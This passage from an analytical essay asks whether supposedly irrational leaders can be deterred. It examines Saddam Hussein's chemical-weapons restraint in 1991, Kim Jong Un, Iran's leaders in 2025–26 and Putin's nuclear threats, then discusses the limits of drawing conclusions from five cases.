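Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s and prepared to use it again in 1991. Woods (2008), in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma’arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, cites a plan to move 13,000 artillery shells of mustard agent and 8,320 rockets of nerve agent out of a single storage complex before the bombing began. In a conversation Iraqi officials recorded in early January, Saddam ordered his advisers to have chemical and germ warheads ready and named Riyadh as a target, but said he would use them "only in case we are obliged". He told the commander of his missile forces to respond to a coalition attack with conventional warheads first. Iraq then fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia and kept its chemical warheads in storage.

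The usual explanation is that the United States deterred him. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave Aziz a veiled warning of nuclear retaliation. Woods, whose team had sifted tens of thousands of translated pages, thinks deterrence is the most plausible explanation but says that the reasons "were not documented".

Aziz had already told colleagues in November that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". *Iraq versus the United States* infers that Iraq's leaders had reached this conclusion on their own, before Baker's warning. But other people had threatened Iraq by then. A Federation of American Scientists page lists several British threats from the autumn of 1990. On 30 September a senior British officer was reported to have promised to answer a chemical attack with battlefield nuclear weapons, and a few days later the foreign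 secretary, Douglas Hurd, spoke of a response that would "completely destroy that country". Iraqi officials had also noticed an American senator's remark about tactical nuclear weapons in August. Baker may have added little to what they already feared, but threats may still have had an effect.

If nuclear threats restrained Saddam, they did so even though Washington did not intend to carry them out. Bush had privately ruled out using nuclear weapons, even in reply to a chemical attack, according to his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October that the American military had no such plans. Saddam apparently was not reassured, since his government studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad and held a large evacuation drill in a suburb of the city.

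David Palkki, the third scholar in the discussion that The Washington Institute summarised, uses these preparations to question the usual explanation. Saddam thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons even if he did not use chemical ones. He also believed they had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s, so he had less reason to fear that a chemical attack would make them start trying. Technical problems do not explain his restraint either, because his weapons chief had told him the warheads were ready. Palkki concludes that these three explanations are insufficient even together, but he still thinks deterrence succeeded, for a variety of reasons.

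Palkki's argument weakens the nuclear explanation without refuting it. Suppose Saddam put the chance of a nuclear strike at 10 per cent if he held back and 60 per cent if he used gas. He would have had good reason to prepare for a strike in either case, and good reason not to use gas. To refute the explanation, Palkki would have to show that Saddam thought the two chances were nearly equal.

Saddam may also have wanted to save his chemical weapons. *Iraq versus the United States* argues that he meant them to deter a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad, and he would have lost that protection by using them early. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested many explanations against the captured records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal part in Iraq's restraint towards Israel. Scholars with access to the same kind of evidence have reached nearly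 opposite conclusions.

The Peninsula, a newspaper in Qatar, quotes the letter from Bush that Baker took to his meeting with Aziz. In it, Bush warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields or use chemical or biological weapons. Iraq burned the oil wells anyway. Saddam may have thought that nobody would start a nuclear war over oil, and the smoke helped to hide his troops from aircraft. But a sceptic could say that in both cases he did whatever seemed militarily useful and ignored the letter.

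Saddam may even have ordered the use of gas. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) collects wartime press reports that he had authorised front-line commanders to use chemical weapons once the ground attack began. A British signals officer said he had heard the release order over the radio. If the reports are right, something other than Saddam's fear of retaliation may have stopped his troops, such as their own fear or the speed of the coalition's advance. But *Iraq versus the United States* quotes a study's judgement that Saddam probably kept the decision for himself. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the captured records have not settled the question.

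*Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) traces Saddam's unwillingness to change strategy before the American invasion of 2003 partly to false lessons he drew from the 1991 war, which he counted as a victory because he had survived it. In September 2002 he agreed to let weapons inspectors back in, but when President George W. Bush demanded in March 2003 that he and his sons leave the country, he stayed. Leaving would certainly have ended his rule, and he hoped the Americans might only bomb Iraq or occupy the south, so staying gave him a small chance of keeping power. A ruler who valued power above everything else would have made the same choice.

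### Kim Jong Un

In 2017 North Korea was close to having missiles that could carry nuclear weapons to American cities, and officials in Washington argued about whether deterrence would work on Kim Jong Un. Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, wrote that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated thousands of Soviet ones. H. R. McMaster, who then held the same post under President Trump, disagreed and asked how classical deterrence theory could apply to a government that treated its own people so brutally. Trump called Kim a madman.

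Brutality is weak evidence on this point. Stalin killed far more of his own people than Kim has, yet he avoided war with the United States. An official at the CIA's Korea centre said publicly that October that Kim wanted to rule for a long time and die peacefully in his own bed. A leader who wants that has a great deal to lose. McMaster's side had better arguments about other dangers, such as Kim selling weapons or using them to blackmail South Korea, but those arguments do not depend on his being irrational.

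Kim's response to American threats was mixed. In August 2017 Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States. North Korea answered with a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. Kim inspected the plan a few days later and put it off. In September he tested what his government called a hydrogen bomb, and in November he tested a missile with the range to reach Washington. McDermott counts these tests as evidence that Trump's threat failed.

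American threats failed to stop North Korea's weapons programme. But a ruler who expects an American invasion might see nuclear weapons as the best way to prevent one, as McDermott recognises, and a harsher threat would make him want them more. Kim could therefore defy the threats over testing and still respond to the threat of war. His postponement of the Guam launch fits this reading, although he may have announced the launch only for effect.

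McDermott suggests that status might influence such a leader more than threats do, and that a White House dinner could achieve more than years of negotiation. Trump had already tried something similar when he met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019. Kim paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests around the time of the meetings, which he had not done in response to Trump's "fire and fury" threat, but he kept his arsenal and resumed the long-range tests in 2022.

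In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. Beres had suggested threatening leaders personally when they do not care enough about their people, and Kim Jong Un's law seems meant to make such threats too dangerous. It also suggests that Kim expects his enemies to weigh consequences and thinks they know what he most fears losing.

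### Iran's leaders

June 2025 was a severe test of the claim that Iran's leaders put ideology ahead of consequences, and of its extreme form, the martyr-state argument. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but attacked the much stronger Americans only once, at a base in Qatar, after giving enough warning for the defenders to prepare. That attack killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Iran's rulers had an excellent opportunity to start the final battle with the United States that they supposedly wanted, and they did not take it.

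However, years of threats had not persuaded them to stop enriching uranium, and they did not give in after the attack either. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By the summer Iran had reached some form of agreement with Washington, but the two governments kept threatening each other. In June Trump spoke of hitting Iran "very hard again", and Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, replied that the Americans "would do better to be careful", according to South China Morning Post's *Iran says ready to respond after Trump’s threat* (2026). PressTV's *Araghchi warns of ‘immediate, powerful’ response to threats against Iranian nation, leadership* (2026) reports that the foreign minister accused Israel of trying to undermine the agreement. PressTV belongs to the Iranian state, and the accusation may have been meant to divide Israel from the United States. But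 a government that thought all compromise sinful would probably not have wanted to be seen defending an agreement with Washington.

The agreement did not bring lasting peace. Gulf News' *Iran threatens wider war if US and Israel strike again* reports that in late October the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told his commanders to prepare a strong response to any new attack. Euronews' *Iran warns of 'geographically unrestricted response' if US attacks* (2026) reports the same warning in broader terms. At the start of December, fighting with American forces escalated sharply. Ali Abdollahi, the head of Iran's armed forces, threatened to destroy energy installations throughout the region if anyone attacked Iran's own, according to Political Wire's *Iran Vows to Hit Energy Sites Across Region* (2026). International Business Times' *Iran Threatens European Countries if They are Used to Launch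 Strikes* (2026) quotes a senior officer who extended the threat to places in Europe used to launch attacks on Iran.

Someone who thinks Iran's leaders weigh consequences can point out that all these threats are conditional. In each one, the leaders specify what an enemy must avoid doing and threaten something that the enemy or its partners value. Governments behave this way when they hope to deter others and have installations of their own to protect. The threats against Europe may be meant to make it riskier for allies to lend the Americans their bases.

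Mistrust explains Iran's defiance without ideology, though someone who thinks ideology comes first can reply that two wars have not made Iran yield, and that a weakened country with any sense would not be threatening more enemies. PressTV's *Iran declares a new calculus of retaliation* (2026) says that the wars strengthened Iran's resolve and deepened its mistrust of Washington. Iran has suffered two attacks, one of them shortly before an agreement, and another round of fighting after the agreement, so its government has reason to doubt that concessions will make it safe.

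The cost-weighing reading seems better supported, mainly because Iran showed restraint towards the United States in June 2025. It could still be wrong, and evidence against it would include Iran destroying its neighbours' energy installations while its own were untouched. Iran's rulers have also changed, so the caution of the men who decided in 2025 may be a poor guide to how Mojtaba Khamenei will act. None of these events involved an Iranian nuclear weapon, the danger that the martyr-state argument was about.

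### Vladimir Putin

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, James Clapper, a former American director of national intelligence, said he thought Putin was "unhinged". President Biden later called him a rational actor who had badly miscalculated. McDermott describes the same disagreement about nuclear weapons. Some observers think the prospect of massive retaliation can deter Putin, while others fear he might use the weapons on impulse if he was losing and thought his legacy was at stake.

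The invasion fits Biden's description quite well. Putin had argued for years that Ukrainians and Russians were one people, and McDermott thinks he wanted the glory of Peter the Great. His forces set out as if they expected a quick victory. American officials said his advisers were afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, which is what McDermott would expect in a personalist dictatorship. When the advance on Kyiv failed, he withdrew from the area within six weeks. A leader with a stable goal and bad information would behave like this. But a leader who had become more reckless with age would too, so the invasion alone does not rule out Clapper's view.

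Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments threatened severe sanctions but ruled out sending troops. The threat did not deter Putin, and more than a year later McDermott found that the sanctions had not changed his war aims or noticeably restrained his army. She explains that some sanctions hurt ordinary Russians, who could not put pressure on him, and others targeted rich men who had little influence over him. In this respect he resembles the ruler in Beres's scheme who does not mind if his people suffer.

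The American threat over nuclear weapons had a different result. In September 2022, as his troops retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, Putin said that he would use all available means to defend Russia and that he was not bluffing. American officials warned him publicly and privately of catastrophic consequences if he used a nuclear weapon. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also publicly opposed nuclear threats. In late October Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no sense, and in November his army abandoned the city of Kherson without using nuclear weapons.

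Deterrence is a reasonable explanation, but there are others. Russian commanders may have doubted that a nuclear weapon would achieve much against scattered troops. Putin had just called up 300,000 reservists and so had another way to hold the front. He may also have been bluffing from the start to discourage the West from arming Ukraine, in which case he never intended to use a nuclear weapon and the warnings did not change his mind. Only private Russian records could show how much weight he gave the warnings.

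The retreat from Kherson bears on McDermott's claim that threats are likely to make such leaders double down, because they believe that only victory will keep them safe. Putin gave up Kherson six weeks after declaring it part of Russia. He accepted an obvious humiliation and remained in power. He continued the war, and in 2023 he announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, so McDermott may be right about his larger aims. But he accepted a limited defeat when the alternative looked worse.

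### What five cases cannot establish

People often call a leader mad after he has surprised them. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Saddam's of Kuwait and Putin's of Ukraine all looked senseless to observers who had not expected them. Jablonsky cites the scholar Richard Betts's warning about hindsight. The German attack in 1941 nearly succeeded, and if it had, historians might now call it a masterstroke. Since people apply the label partly out of surprise, a list of "mad" leaders will include many who defied threats and few who had equally strange goals but quietly gave way. Achen and Snidal found much the same problem in case studies of failed deterrence.

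Defying a threat is also weak evidence that a leader is mad. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* examines why the coalition and Iraq each failed to deter the other. American intelligence expected Iraq to use chemical weapons in any war over Kuwait, yet few people questioned Bush's sanity when he attacked.

Lebow noted that successful deterrence may leave no trace, and Hitler's orders about gas are a rare exception. Historians have transcripts of Saddam's private conversations, interviews with his officials and the memoirs of his missile commander, and they still disagree about why he held back. They have much less evidence about Kim, Putin and Iran's present leaders.

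The cases also cannot show whether these leaders had transitive preferences, because none of the leaders faced the same choices repeatedly under stable conditions. Their behaviour suggests only that they cared about consequences, and a ruler with cyclic preferences may care about them too.

Finally, five leaders is a very small sample. If one in ten of the leaders whom people call mad could not be deterred by any threat, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that five picked at random were all deterrable. If the share were one in four, the chance would be 24 per cent. These five were not picked at random, either. They are famous, and all of them kept power for years, which a ruler with no consistent aims might find difficult. Such a ruler would be more likely to hold power briefly, perhaps during a coup or a collapse, when foreign governments would have little time to find out what he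 wanted.
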